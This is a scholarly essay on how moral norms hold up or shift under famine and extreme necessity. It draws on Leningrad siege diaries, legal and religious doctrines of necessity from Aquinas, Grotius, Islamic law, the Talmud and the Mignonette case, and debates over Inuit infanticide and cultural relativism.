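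Scholars disagree about what this did to the city's morals. Yarov (2017), in *Leningrad, 1941-42*, argues that collective morality went through a "degradation" between late October 1941 and the following spring. Jeffrey Hass, a sociologist who has worked with more than 120 diaries and recollections and with police and health reports, concludes that the experience of mass death did not degrade morality. They disagree partly because Yarov is describing how badly people came to treat one another, while Hass is struck by how much this horrified them.

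### What the diaries can show

The Soviet authorities encouraged people to keep diaries, planning to use them for a history of the siege. But in 1949–50, Stalin purged many of the city's wartime leaders, and the diaries disappeared into the archives. By the mid-1960s there was an official story of heroism, and many survivors fitted their memories to it. Yarov found that some diarists had changed their own entries. One changed "How rapidly we deteriorated" to "How rapidly our canteens deteriorated." Censors also cut *The Book of the Siege*, a collection of survivors' testimony. According to Pawletko (2021), in *Co w Polsce wiemy o blokadzie Leningradu?*, Russian readers had to wait until 2013 for the full text.

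The historian Alexis Peri studied 125 unpublished diaries for her book *The War Within*. According to Dean's (2018) review of the book, she found that altruism and cooperation appear in survivors' memoirs and interviews but rarely in the diaries. This is probably mainly because survivors later remembered the siege as kinder than it was. But Yarov points out that people tended to write down what seemed unusual or dramatic, so they may have left out ordinary help between relatives. Some diarists also listed every slight.

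Hass, by contrast, finds that interviews from the late 1970s closely match the wartime diaries, even on forbidden subjects such as cannibalism and rape. So survivors could still speak frankly about these subjects decades later. The historian Tatiana Voronina warns about how outsiders use the diaries, complaining that a British journalist picked out the most provocative quotations from Peri's material.

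Diarists may have been afraid of the secret police, though Hass thinks starvation was a more realistic threat to them than the police were. Educated people kept a large share of the diaries. Thousands of Leningraders were bedridden and judged the whole city by the few people they saw. But some diarists wrote until they died, so the diaries are less biased towards survivors than the memoirs.

In her earlier dissertation, *Minds Under Siege*, Peri cautions that diaries show how people interpreted what was happening to them, but don't give direct access to their innermost thoughts. That is a serious limitation for studying what people felt. It is less serious for studying which rules they recognized, because someone who writes down an excuse thinks that what she did needs one, even if the excuse is false.

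### Sharing and stealing bread

Families expected to divide their bread fairly, and people who broke this rule usually did so in secret. Whoever fetched the rations might eat some on the way home, then claim that the shop had given short weight or that a thief had attacked them. They had reason to lie only because the others still expected their share.

It was often unclear what fairness required. Many mothers gave part of their bread to their children. But it was usually the mother who queued for food, and if she collapsed in the street, the rest of the family might die too. Yarov also writes about people who could feed one child only at the cost of another's life. Some families kept a dead relative in the flat so they could go on using that person's ration card. They put off a duty to the dead to feed the living, and it isn't obvious that they cared less about either.

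Official accounts later celebrated the family as the foundation of survival, but Peri's diarists more often described it as a source of painful obligation. Quarrels over crumbs destroyed marriages. People often broke the rule of sharing within the family and resented it, but they still seem to have recognized it, since otherwise they would have had less reason to find the obligation painful.

Stealing from strangers was more open. Thieves snatched bread from old people leaving the shops, and they took ration cards, without which the owner could starve to death. Orphanage staff stole food from the children, although almost everyone regarded this as the worst crime of all.

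Bystanders did not help victims of theft, because they would have lost their places in the queue. According to The New York Review of Books, people acted together only when someone jumped the queue outside a bakery. This may be because a queue-jumper threatened everybody behind him and they could push him out without giving up their places, whereas chasing a thief could mean going home without bread. Accusing canteen workers of theft was also dangerous, because they controlled the food. So people could keep condemning theft while doing almost nothing to stop it.

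But some people probably also came to see theft as less wrong. Yarov writes that it was difficult to be the first to behave immorally, but once others were doing it, immoral acts "did not seem so terrible". That describes a change in how wrong the acts seemed, not only in whether people punished them.

*Norms and Survival in the Heat of War* (Hass, 2011) argues that the norms against theft and cannibalism were weak in marginal cases but powerful when a central norm, or a real and visible person, was under threat. This would explain why someone might steal from an anonymous store of food but not from a neighbour's child. It fits less well with the people who pulled bread out of an old woman's hands. Most people seem to have applied the rule against theft only to the worst cases, and some broke it even then.

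### Helping the fallen and burying the dead

That winter people walked past men and women who had collapsed in the street. One diarist, Nina Kobyzeva, saw passers-by leave a starving person who was freezing and crying for help. "But how could we help?" she wrote, adding that they could barely stand themselves. People commonly believed that anyone who tried to lift another person might fall too and never get up.

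Kobyzeva excuses herself and the others because they were weak, but she assumes that they would have owed the dying person help if they had been stronger. The duty to help now applied only to people with the strength for it, and hardly anyone had that strength. Another diarist, Irina Zelenskaia, was less forgiving and thought the struggle to survive had dehumanized people and made them indifferent to everyone but themselves. Neither woman treated walking past as normal. Weakness cannot excuse everything that happened in the street, though, because some people stole ration cards from those who had fainted.

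Others did help, and Leningraders warmly remembered starving people who broke off some of their bread for a stranger in a worse state. One schoolgirl recalled an army officer who took her to the commanders' dining room, gave her his meal and sat crying. Two of his own children were in occupied territory. But soldiers were better fed than most civilians, so he did not face the same choice as Kobyzeva.

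Burial is better evidence that an old standard survived, because starving people were willing to give up food to have their dead buried. Hass describes how burial practice declined over the winter. At first, families pulled coffins to the cemetery on sleds. Later, they or someone they had hired took the body, wrapped in linen, to a morgue or a mass grave. In the end, people left bodies in courtyards and on the street.

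One man who was already pulling a corpse to the cemetery advertised that he would take another for 300 grams of bread. The usual price for having a body taken away and buried was far higher. The diarist Mariia Fëdorova put it at a kilogram of bread (eight days' worth at the lowest ration), a litre of vodka and 800 or 900 roubles. An acquaintance of hers who removed corpses as a business could clear 1,000 roubles in a day from 15 bodies, after paying a bribe of 500. She recorded the sums without approving or condemning him, which Hass interprets as resignation.

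Zelenskaia, who had complained of everyone's indifference, went to great trouble to bury people close to her. When a man she called Uncle Petya died, her son-in-law built a coffin although he was weak, and they drove the body to the cemetery and dug a separate grave. A few months later she and some friends buried another friend in a makeshift coffin. She took a kilogram of bread in case she needed to bribe anyone. She knew that few Leningraders had such a funeral that winter, and few had the use of a car.

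Sofiia Buriakova, a religious woman, prepared a Christian burial for her brother, but state workers took his body before she could reach it, and she never learned where it went. Her father died in March 1942 after asking her not to put him in a mass grave. She had little choice, but she paid a worker to lay him at a particular end of the grave so that she would know where to pray. When her husband died in May, she made a coffin herself, arranged a cathedral service and got him a grave of his own.

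Hass believes she went to such lengths for her husband because she had failed the other two. Rations had also improved by May, which must have made it easier. But she wanted much the same for all three, and what she could do for them changed from one death to the next.

Most people accepted doing less for the dead than they would once have thought decent. The line of bodies without coffins shocked Elena Averianova-Fedorova, but it comforted her a little that relatives were pulling them. She thought it much worse when trucks carried bodies away "like firewood". The officials who inspected the mass graves worried mainly about epidemics and public order, but in one report they warned that the state of a burial site could make civilians indignant, so they evidently expected people to still care.

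### Trading with the well fed

Starving people bartered their possessions for food, often with those whose jobs gave them access to it. The buyers don't seem to have felt much guilt about this. In *Wartime Suffering and Survival* (2021), Hass describes barter as a banal fact of life for educated Leningraders, although they resented the market. He finds that workers took a more pragmatic view.

People blamed food sellers. One diarist, quoted in The Spectator, complained that bread sellers were robbing everyone and wore gold and expensive furs "without any shame at all". The diarist thought they ought to have been ashamed. Canteen customers counted the pieces of macaroni in their soup and noticed that the staff never seemed to get thinner.

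Leningraders came to suspect anyone who looked healthy. The writer Izrail Metter declared that a person who did not look starved was a scoundrel. "Blockade wife" was a sarcastic name for the mistress of an official who could keep her fed. When one of these women undressed at a public bath, a bony woman warned her to stay away because "we might eat you", and the blockade wife screamed and ran.

The suspicion of well-fed people in Leningrad looks more like a new norm than the decay of an old one. In peacetime nobody has to explain a normal weight, but during the siege it suggested that a person had taken food from others, and people enforced the norm with contempt. The norm was crude, since some people ate better only because the state had given them a better ration card. But it rested on an old belief that nobody should profit from other people's hunger.

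### Cannibalism

The police arrested some 1,700 people for cannibalism, fewer than one in a thousand of those in the city. *Tragic Agency and a Final Rubicon* (David-Fox, 2023), a discussion of Hass's 2021 book, reports 494 arrests in the first half of February 1942 alone. The police were also starving and must have missed cases, while rumours of murdered children and human meat in market pies probably made cannibalism seem more common than it was. Hass thinks there were fewer cases than one might expect, and that we can learn more about the city from most people's refusal than from the arrests.

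There was no law against cannibalism, so the courts convicted cannibals of banditry and had them shot if they were sane. But even in the worst months, prosecutors were less harsh towards those who had eaten from corpses than towards those who had killed for meat.

Most of those arrested were women refugees who had no right to a bread ration, according to John Barber's foreword to Yarov. Yarov was haunted by cases among trade school pupils, many of whom came from other parts of the Soviet Union and were cut off from their families. It is hard to tell whether hunger or isolation mattered more. The refugees were hungrier than almost anyone, but they may also have had fewer people nearby who knew them and would have been horrified.

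A 17-year-old who admitted to stealing corpses from a graveyard told the court that other people were doing the same. He blamed the violence of the war and said he had briefly departed from his normal, cultured self. He begged to be spared so that he could study music, but the tribunal ordered him shot. We can't know whether he was ashamed, because someone pleading for his life will say whatever he thinks the judges want to hear. But he clearly knew which standard he had broken, and he did not argue that hunger had abolished it. Hass found only one defendant who seemed to enjoy breaking the taboo.

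The rule against eating pets was much weaker than the rule against cannibalism. Leningraders ate cats and dogs, and they called people who did so *koshkoedy* and *sobakoedy*. These words were modelled on the Russian for cannibalism, which suggests that some disgust remained. But hunger broke down this rule, while nearly everyone endured the same hunger without eating human flesh, so hunger did not weaken every prohibition equally.

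### Professed standards and hatred of the starving

Yarov found that Leningraders continued to profess the old standards while breaking them. His article on gratitude, *For Me You are the Most Close and the Dearest Person*, reports that they still thought it right to help their families, the old, women and children. People also gave small, poor gifts to thank those who had helped them, and this became a custom during the siege. These gifts are more convincing than declarations because the givers had almost nothing. Yarov's book examines the arguments people used to justify themselves when they fell short.

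In a Times Higher Education review of Yarov's book, A. W. Purdue notes that the same person could be generous on one occasion and compromise their principles on another. If the siege had simply destroyed people's concern for others, we would expect anyone who became ruthless to stay that way at least until the food returned. Like the household that hid its grain, a woman who shared her bread on Monday might care just as much about others on Tuesday but refuse to share because her son had lost his ration card. But it is also possible that her concern weakened when she was hungriest and revived after she had eaten.

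Some evidence supports this less comforting explanation. Purdue describes how the group that people thought of as "us" shrank to the immediate family and then, often, to one person. Leningraders called people visibly ruined by hunger "dystrophics". These people moved slowly, lost their teeth and sometimes could not speak. Others looked at them with fear and horror, and one observer wrote that "they hate dystrophics, the starving". A person too weak to lift a dying man had an excuse for walking past him, but her weakness doesn't explain why she would hate him. She may have feared becoming like him, or hatred may have made it easier to refuse him help. Starvation may also have changed her feelings directly, as it seems to have done to the volunteers in Minnesota.

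People could also lose their affection for their families. Beevor writes that a death was often a relief to the rest of the household because they had one fewer person to feed, and that they felt grief and guilt only after the famine, when their former emotions returned. A woman who searched apparently abandoned flats for surviving children found people lying in bed beside dead relatives, completely indifferent. Some of Peri's diarists thought the siege was remaking human nature, which Soviet socialism had tried and failed to do.

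Hass would reply that many people who looked numb were really suffering from their own powerlessness. His diarists walked around the corpses, then went home and wrote about their horror, and one expected to remember the sight for life. The diaries are good evidence about the people who wrote them, but keeping a diary took some strength and interest in the world, and someone who lay indifferent beside a dead relative was probably not writing one. We may therefore overestimate from the diaries how many people went on judging themselves by the old standards.

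## Which moral codes already contain rules for emergencies?

The Leningrad diarist Nina Kobyzeva was working out an exception for herself when she excused people who walked past the dying. Jurists in several legal and religious traditions wrote such exceptions down, often centuries before the famine or siege in which people needed them. Someone who acts on one of these written exceptions changes his behavior but not his rules, so a man who takes bread in a famine may be obeying the same code that kept him from taking it the year before.

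### Taking another person's food

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held both that theft is always wrong and that a starving man may take the bread he needs. He reconciles these claims in *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that God provided material things to meet human needs. Human law divides these things among owners, but it can't cancel their purpose, so the rich owe their surplus to the poor. Since no one can help everybody, each owner normally decides whom to help. But if someone's need is obvious and urgent and there is no other remedy, he may take what is at hand, openly or secretly. Aquinas says this isn't theft, because what he takes to stay alive "becomes his own property by reason of that need". He may also take it for a neighbour who is starving.

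A church ruling imposed three weeks' penance on anyone who stole food because of hunger. Aquinas replies that the ruling covers people whose need was not urgent, so a person who takes food in urgent need does not sin.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his 1625 book on the law of war and peace. He believed that people once held everything in common and later agreed to divide it. He reasoned that they would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, so they must have meant the old right of common use to revive in cases of extreme necessity. For the same reason, when food runs short on a voyage, everyone on board must add his provisions to a common stock.

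Grotius worried that people would abuse this right, so he limited it. A starving person must first appeal to a magistrate or plead with the owner. He may not take anything from an owner who needs it just as badly, and he must return it or pay for it when he can. Some writers objected that nobody owes compensation for exercising his own right. Grotius answered that this was a kind of permission rather than a full right, and that it lasts only as long as the necessity does.

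Philosophers still disagree about whether either explanation works. *Grotius on Property and the Right of Necessity* (2018) observes that most people accept such a right, along with the duty to compensate the owner, but that the right has been surprisingly hard to justify. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf agreed with Grotius that a person who takes out of desperate need is not a thief, but he rejected the idea that common ownership revives. *Grotius And Pufendorf On The Right Of Necessity* argues that he failed to replace that idea with another justification. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) defends Aquinas's view that the taking is not theft, provided the owner doesn't need the goods herself.

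Hume's argument that extreme want suspends the rules of property left both the hungry neighbour and the household with the hidden grain free to act. Under Grotius's rules, the household may keep its grain if it has only enough to survive on, and must give some up if it has more. The Leningraders who snatched bread from old women outside the shops were stealing even by this standard, because their victims were also starving. A crowd that emptied a merchant's full granary after he had refused to sell would not be stealing. A count of thefts can't distinguish people who abandoned the norm against theft from people who followed its exception, so anyone who wants to know whether a famine has weakened the norm should look at whom people took from, whether they asked first and whether they paid later.

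### Necessity in Islamic law

Muslim jurists call their principle of necessity *darura*. *Necessity in Islamic Law* (Al-Mutairi, 1997) describes how the four main Sunni schools of law apply it. The Qur'an bans carrion, blood and pork, but the same verse says that a person who eats them out of necessity, without wilful disobedience or excess, is guiltless. One report about Muhammad gives an idea of how hungry a person has to be. A man from a land where people went hungry asked when they could eat animals they found dead, and Muhammad said they could if they had no milk in the morning, none in the evening and no store of dates.

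Necessity affects different prohibitions in different ways. A starving man who eats pork does nothing wrong. A man who denies God aloud under threat of death still does something forbidden, but he bears no guilt. Killing an innocent person stays forbidden whatever the threat, and people on a sinking boat may not throw some passengers overboard to save the others.

Muslim jurists allow a starving person to take food, by force if necessary, from an owner who has enough and will neither give it nor sell it at the market price. Most of them then require him to pay for it. Some excuse those who are too poor to pay, and the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim thought that a starving person owed nothing, because other Muslims had a duty to feed him. Hume and Reid had a similar disagreement about whether a famine ends the owner's right or only overrides it.

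Umar, the second caliph, suspended the punishment for theft, amputation of the hand, in a year of famine. Al-Mutairi gives two reasons. Hungry people had a right to take food to save their lives, and there were so many of them that judges could not easily tell them from real thieves. The second reason does not depend on whether theft had become acceptable. Someone counting amputations that year would have seen enforcement collapse, even though neither the rule nor its exception had changed.

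Clerics applied the food rules during the Syrian civil war. In October 2013, during the festival of Eid al-Adha, a group of them ruled in a video that people in the besieged suburbs of Damascus could eat cats, dogs and donkeys. According to Religlaw's *Clerics rule besieged Damascus residents may eat dogs*, others had issued similar rulings in Homs and Aleppo when the fighting there was at its worst. The Damascus clerics called their ruling a cry for help to the whole world and warned that the living might have to eat the dead next. The Syrian Observer's *Fatwa Permitting the Eating of Meat of "Cats, Dogs and Donkeys"* reports that the sheikh of one mosque in Yarmouk, a refugee camp in the south of the city, limited his permission to people who were close to starving to death.

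These rulings weren't strictly needed, because necessity itself lifts the ban. But they may have reassured people who weren't sure their hunger was bad enough to lift it. Syria Untold's *Eating Cats as Resistance to Submission* (2013) quotes the local media office as saying that hunger was driving residents to eat cats, "especially after the approving fatwas".

But other residents of Yarmouk demonstrated against the ruling, saying it would strip them of their humanity and demanding "bread and liberty". An activist in Homs said that people there rejected the earlier ruling and hoped nobody would ever repeat it. Some of this opposition was probably political, since agreeing to eat cats could look like agreeing to the siege. It also suggests that a code can remove the sin from an act without removing the disgust or humiliation. The Leningraders who ate cats had no cleric's permission, and they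 also found it degrading and had a mocking word for people who did it.

The principle can also be applied well beyond hunger. The Egyptian jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri argued that a capitalist society's general need for capital makes ordinary bank interest lawful, though it would become unlawful again if capitalism ended. Under his argument, the exception would apply every day for as long as capitalism lasted. Most Muslim jurists reject his argument because banks could raise money by lawful means, such as sharing profits with their clients.

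### "Who is to say that your blood is redder?"

In the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, saving a life overrides the Sabbath and nearly every other law. The rabbis based this on a verse in Leviticus that says a person shall "live by" God's laws, which they took to mean that nobody should die by them. According to Hadran's *Sanhedrin 74*, sages meeting in Lod voted for three exceptions, requiring a person to accept death rather than commit idolatry, forbidden sexual relations or murder.

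The Talmud supports the rule against murder with an argument instead of a verse. A man told the sage Rabba that the local lord had ordered him to kill someone and would kill him if he refused. Rabba said he must let himself be killed, because no one could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. The permission to break other laws depends on the value of the life it saves. Here a life will be lost either way, and the man has no grounds for preferring his own.

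The sages disagreed about idolatry. Rabbi Ishmael thought a person could worship an idol to save his life if he did it in private. Under some kinds of danger, the law becomes stricter. When the authorities are trying to make Jews give up their religion, a Jew must die rather than break even a minor rule, such as, in one sage's example, by changing the strap of a sandal to the style that non-Jews wore. The same applies at any time if someone orders him to break a rule in front of ten other Jews.

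This makes sense if the strap has come to stand for the whole religion. But if outsiders saw a man break the Sabbath to save a life one year and die over a sandal strap the next, they could easily conclude that his values had changed, even though he had followed the same code both times.

A harder case appears in a passage translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Two people are walking through a wasteland, and one has a jug of water. If they share it, both will die, but if only one drinks, he will reach a settlement. Ben Petura taught that both should drink and die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. People accepted this until Rabbi Akiva cited the verse "your brother shall live with you" and concluded that your own life comes first.

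Akiva's ruling lets the man with the jug keep it, and Grotius's rule about equal need implies the same. The ruling does not give the other traveller permission to kill him for it. So a person may let someone die to save himself even where he may not kill to do so, and a family can refuse its last grain to a dying neighbour without breaking the rule against murder.

The twentieth-century rabbi known as the Hazon Ish tried to reconcile the two views. According to My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 62*, he suggested that Ben Petura wanted the travellers to share only if there was some point in prolonging both their lives, presumably because they might find more water. On that reading, the two sages may have been answering different questions. But if Ben Petura meant what the passage says, he and Akiva had the same scripture and facts and disagreed about whether it is better for one traveller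 to survive than for both to die together.

### The custom of the sea

English judges faced a case of this kind in 1884. The yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic on 5 July, and its crew of four escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no water. They were Captain Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a sailor named Brooks, and Richard Parker, the 17-year-old ship's boy. They caught a turtle, but by the twentieth day they had eaten nothing for more than a week, and Parker was very ill. Dudley killed him with Stephens's agreement. Brooks refused to take part in the killing, though he ate some of the body. A ship rescued the three men four days later.

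The survivors told the whole story as soon as they landed at Falmouth, and some people there regarded them as heroes, according to the law firm Canestrini Lex. Sailors had long accepted that castaways could kill and eat one of their group if they drew lots for it. The men's openness suggests they expected this custom to cover them. By contrast, Leningraders who ate the family's bread on the way home lied about it, as people usually do when they know they have broken a rule. But the sailors also said they had been like mad wolves and not in their right minds, which sounds more like an excuse than a claim to have acted properly.

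In any case, they hadn't followed the custom. Dudley had suggested drawing lots, but Brooks objected, and in the end Dudley chose the weakest.

The defence argued that the killing was necessary to save the other three. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. It also found that, even if somebody had to be killed, there was no more need to kill Parker than to kill Dudley, Stephens or Brooks. It left the judges to decide whether this was murder, and Coleridge held for all five of them in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* that it was. He asked who was to judge this sort of necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives, which is very close to Rabba's question about blood. If the person who stands to gain decides, he will choose someone who can't resist. Coleridge added that a man sometimes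 has a duty to sacrifice his own life, as a captain does for his crew.

Coleridge's ruling, one of the best known against killing in an emergency, also relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. Hale had rejected, for England, the doctrine that all goods become common in extreme need. Under English law, a starving man who stole food was guilty of a crime punishable by death. Coleridge reasoned that if hunger did not excuse theft, it could hardly excuse murder.

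The judges sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, though Coleridge admitted that judges often have to "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". The government reduced the sentences to six months in prison but kept the rule that necessity does not excuse murder.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be close and, unlike ordinary defeat, unusual and horrifying, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people.

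Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. In late 1940 Britain had no major ally still fighting, a Nazi victory seemed possible, and bombers were its only means of attacking Germany. At night the bombers were too inaccurate to hit much smaller than a city. Walzer thinks Britain could justify bombing cities then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and made defeat unlikely. Most of the bombing, including the destruction of Dresden in 1945, came after that. He also thinks German civilians kept their right not to be attacked even in 1940, so the leaders who overrode that right were guilty of a wrong even though they had to do it.

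Walzer accepts that a private person may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, so he agrees with Coleridge about cases like Dudley's. He then has to explain why a political community may kill innocent people to save itself. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady challenges him on this in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). If the exception exists to protect a people and its way of life, a stateless people or a rebel movement facing destruction could claim it too, and use it to defend bombing cafés. If it exists to protect states, Coady sees no good reason why having a state should count for so much. The objection seems to me a reason to doubt the exception altogether, because nearly every group that attacks civilians believes its survival is at stake.

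States have not written Walzer's exception into the treaties. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks on civilians and makes no allowance for desperate cases. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing that statement, and the president's casting vote carried it.

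### How far the codes agree

The religious jurists and Grotius allow people to break rules about property or food to save a life, but the Talmud, the Sunni schools and the English judges all forbid killing an innocent person to do so. Part of the reason is that the owner of a loaf can be repaid, which is why Grotius and most Muslim jurists insist on repayment, but a person who has been killed cannot be compensated. Eating forbidden food such as pork or cat meat takes nothing from another person.

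This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the traditions are not independent. Grotius cited the theologians, Hale was answering writers like Grotius, and Jewish, Christian and Muslim jurists share many stories and ideas. They were also learned men, mostly well fed, writing for posterity. Unwritten emergency rules can be quite different. On Tikopia, people agreed that the chiefs should survive a famine, whoever else had to die, which put rank above lives. The custom of the sea allowed killing after a fair draw, and Walzer allows it for the sake of a nation. The ban on killing the innocent would look much weaker in a list that began with sailors, chiefs and generals.

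Other duties besides protecting life also stay fixed. Al-Mutairi reports that jurists rank the preservation of religion above the preservation of life, so a man can't stay home from a holy war because he might die. Yet they excuse a man who denies God under threat of death, as long as he keeps his faith inwardly. The sages at Lod, by contrast, required a Jew to die rather than worship an idol. If one man gives in to his persecutors and the other lets them kill him, we can't conclude that the second was more devout, because each may have been following his own law.

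The disputed cases also show that people can draw different rules from the same hardship. Ben Petura and Akiva reached opposite conclusions about the same jug of water, as did Grotius and Hale about the same starving thief. People facing the same famine could therefore behave differently because they already held different rules, even if hunger hadn't changed anyone's norms.

Where a code contains an exception that people accept, the well fed and the starving can agree about what a starving person should do. Aquinas and a starving man would both say that the man may take bread. It is less clear that well-fed and starving people would agree about Dudley's killing of the cabin boy. Coleridge conceded that he might have failed to live up to his own ruling, but he didn't say whether he would still have believed it was right after twenty days in the boat.

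## Do harsh customs show different values, or the same values in harder conditions?

The crew of the *Mignonette* spent just over three weeks in their boat, but where food runs short every winter, a desperate act may become an ordinary custom. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met an Inuit woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. The American philosopher James Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, reports that Inuit parents could decide for themselves whether to kill a newborn, that they killed girls more often than boys, and that nobody thought worse of them for it. Families also left old people in the snow to die once they were too feeble to contribute.

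In Leningrad and Abyei, lies and shame showed that people still recognized the norms they had broken. But people have no reason to lie about a custom that everyone accepts, or to be ashamed of it, so we need other evidence of what they value.

### Why parents killed infants, and how often

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who studied violence from an evolutionary perspective (Vance and Shackelford, *Martin Daly and Margo Wilson*, 2021), searched ethnographic records of sixty societies for the circumstances in which parents kill newborn babies. Most fell into three groups: the mother's husband was not the father, the baby was deformed or very ill, or the parents lacked the means to raise it. Lack of means accounted for about half, and included twins, a birth too soon after the last one, and a mother with no man to support her.

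Scarcity explains why a mother who can nurse only one baby gives up a twin. It explains less well why people would kill a child born of adultery, who needs no more food than any other child. A husband who refuses to feed another man's baby may leave its mother as badly off as a widow, but his refusal would still need explaining. The survey also counts kinds of circumstances rather than babies killed, so a reason that many societies recognize could still account for few deaths.

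By the late 1970s, according to *Introduction and Overview*, the opening of a book on infanticide, biologists had often seen animals kill their young where there was no sign of crowding or other abnormal conditions. Biologists had once assumed that animals did this only under stress, such as overcrowding. The observations are a reason not to assume that hardship must be the cause when human parents kill their children, though they don't tell us why parents do it.

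It is hard to say how common the Inuit custom was. Much of the argument depends on early censuses that found many more boys than girls. Smith, Smith and colleagues (1994) name three possible explanations in the subtitle of *Inuit Sex-Ratio Variation*: population control, ethnographic error and parental manipulation. Error is easy to imagine, because a visitor who counted married girls as women would record too few girls.

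Biology can't explain a large surplus of boys. *Sex ratios in the arctic*, which uses data from 27 jurisdictions around the Arctic, puts the ratio at birth at about 1.05 boys to each girl, and the ratios among Greenland Inuit in 1900 and today are similar. So if a count found far more boys than girls, either girls were dying after birth or the count was wrong. The Greenland figures also suggest that the custom was not equally common everywhere. If parents there had been killing many girls before anyone recorded the births, the ratio in 1900 should have been higher. But missionaries had been working in Greenland since the 1720s, so we may not be able to infer much from these figures about more isolated groups.

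There is even less evidence of how often families abandoned old people. A census can't show whether a missing grandmother was left in the snow or died in her sleep, and Rachels gives no estimate.

### Infant deaths in north-eastern Brazil

The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes studied mothers' feelings directly, in a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil where many babies died. In a 1985 article and her 1992 book *Death Without Weeping*, she argued that mothers who expected to lose children held back their love until a baby seemed likely to live. They thought some babies had no will to live, gave those babies less care, and often did not cry when they died. But a child who survived against expectations could become a favourite.

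If she is right, scarcity limited what mothers could do for their babies and also affected when they began to love them.

Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who had also worked with poor families in north-eastern Brazil, replied to the article in 1988. They argued that mothers went to great lengths to get treatment for sick babies but often failed because of poverty and bad health services. They explained the mothers' dry eyes by the belief that a dead baby became an angel, and that its mother's tears would wet its wings and keep it from flying to heaven.

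This is a strong objection to using a mother's lack of tears as evidence, since a mother who holds them back for the baby's sake is still grieving. It doesn't explain as well why a mother would give a weak baby less care while it was alive. But a mother who can't save both her children may put her effort into the stronger one while loving them equally. Each account may be true of some mothers.

### Duncker on what an act means

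Nations and Rebhun made a kind of argument that the psychologist Karl Duncker had set out in 1939. Duncker belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive things as parts of a whole, and he thought the same was true of moral judgment. He argued that when two societies judge what looks like the same act differently, the act usually means something different in each, because people understand it in a different context. The societies' underlying values may be the same.

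Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* explains this with Duncker's example of lending money at interest. In biblical times it was a sin, because people mostly borrowed out of desperation and a lender who charged interest was exploiting their need. Under capitalism, people borrow to invest, so it seems fair for the lender to share the profit. Duncker concluded that these were "two different meanings of money-lending", not two valuations of usury.

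Duncker applied the same reasoning to an Inuit man who kills his aged parent. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, the example depends on the man's society approving of the killing as a way to spare the parent suffering. Duncker held that this is a different act from killing a parent in a society that would call it murder, so the two societies' values need not conflict.

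The example is less convincing than the one about interest, because it depends on why the old people were killed. Rachels describes them as too feeble to contribute, which suggests that the family wanted to save food. A son might have wanted both to save food and to end his parent's suffering. But if he would have kept a parent who was in pain but still useful, and abandoned one who was comfortable but no longer useful, it would be hard to describe the custom as mercy.

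### Rachels on necessity

Rachels argues that the Inuit loved their children as much as anyone does and killed some of them because they had to. They couldn't farm in the Arctic, so they moved around to find food. A mother nursed each child for four years or more and could carry only one baby in her parka. Before killing a baby, parents looked for someone to adopt it, and childless couples were glad to. Rachels concludes that "life forces upon them choices that we do not have to make".

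The adoptions are his best evidence, because parents who did not care whether a baby lived would have had little reason to find it a home.

His explanation of why girls were killed is weaker. He says that families needed boys because men did the hunting, and that so many hunters died young that women would otherwise have greatly outnumbered men. He quotes a writer who estimated that, without female infanticide, an average group would have had one and a half times as many females as "food-producing males". But that phrase excludes boys, so if the females included girls, the estimate overstates the imbalance. And although hunger is a physical fact, the rule that men hunt is partly a custom. The rule gave families a reason to prefer sons, but a society in which more women hunted could have faced the same winters without that reason.

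It is also unclear whose survival was at stake. In 1999 Rachels wrote that drastic measures were sometimes necessary for the family to survive. A later edition of *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* refers to the group instead. These are different claims, since parents who wanted a son to feed them in old age may have killed a daughter whom the group could have supported. This seems to be roughly the distinction Smith and colleagues draw between "population control" and "parental manipulation".

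Rachels also argues more generally that every society must value its young, because a society that neglected them would die out. This shows that a society must raise enough children to survive, but not that it must value each child. The woman Rasmussen met could have raised ten children, which is more than enough to replace two parents.

Rachels also never returns to the custom of leaving old people in the snow to die. His argument from survival wouldn't account for it, since a group can abandon everyone over sixty and still raise enough children to survive.

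### Can every difference be explained away?

Philosophers who believe that morality is objective often argue that an apparent moral disagreement is really about something else. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) calls these "diffusing" explanations. One of the most common is that both societies accept the same general principle, such as promoting human welfare, but apply it in different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that anyone offering such an explanation has to show that it is the best one for the case, not just a possible one.

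We can nearly always find a shared principle if we make it vague enough. The same entry discusses courage. Almost everyone values courage if it means facing difficulty for the sake of something good, but warriors and pacifists will call very different acts courageous. If it means facing death in battle, they will agree about which acts are courageous but not about whether to admire them.

The same is true of caring for one's children. Almost every parent accepts that children matter. But the Inuit did not accept the rule "never kill a healthy baby", and the vaguer rule "do the best you can for your family" leaves open whether a newborn girl already counts as family. Two people who disagree about that may both sincerely accept this rule.

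People can also share values but rank them differently. The philosopher David Wong thinks this explains many cases where we disagree with someone but can see that their view is reasonable. Suppose two societies both value babies and the survival of older children. One allows parents to kill a baby only if an older child would otherwise starve, and the other allows it if the older children would merely go hungry. Under the same conditions they would make different choices, and this would be a difference in values, even though both would give the same list if asked what they care about.

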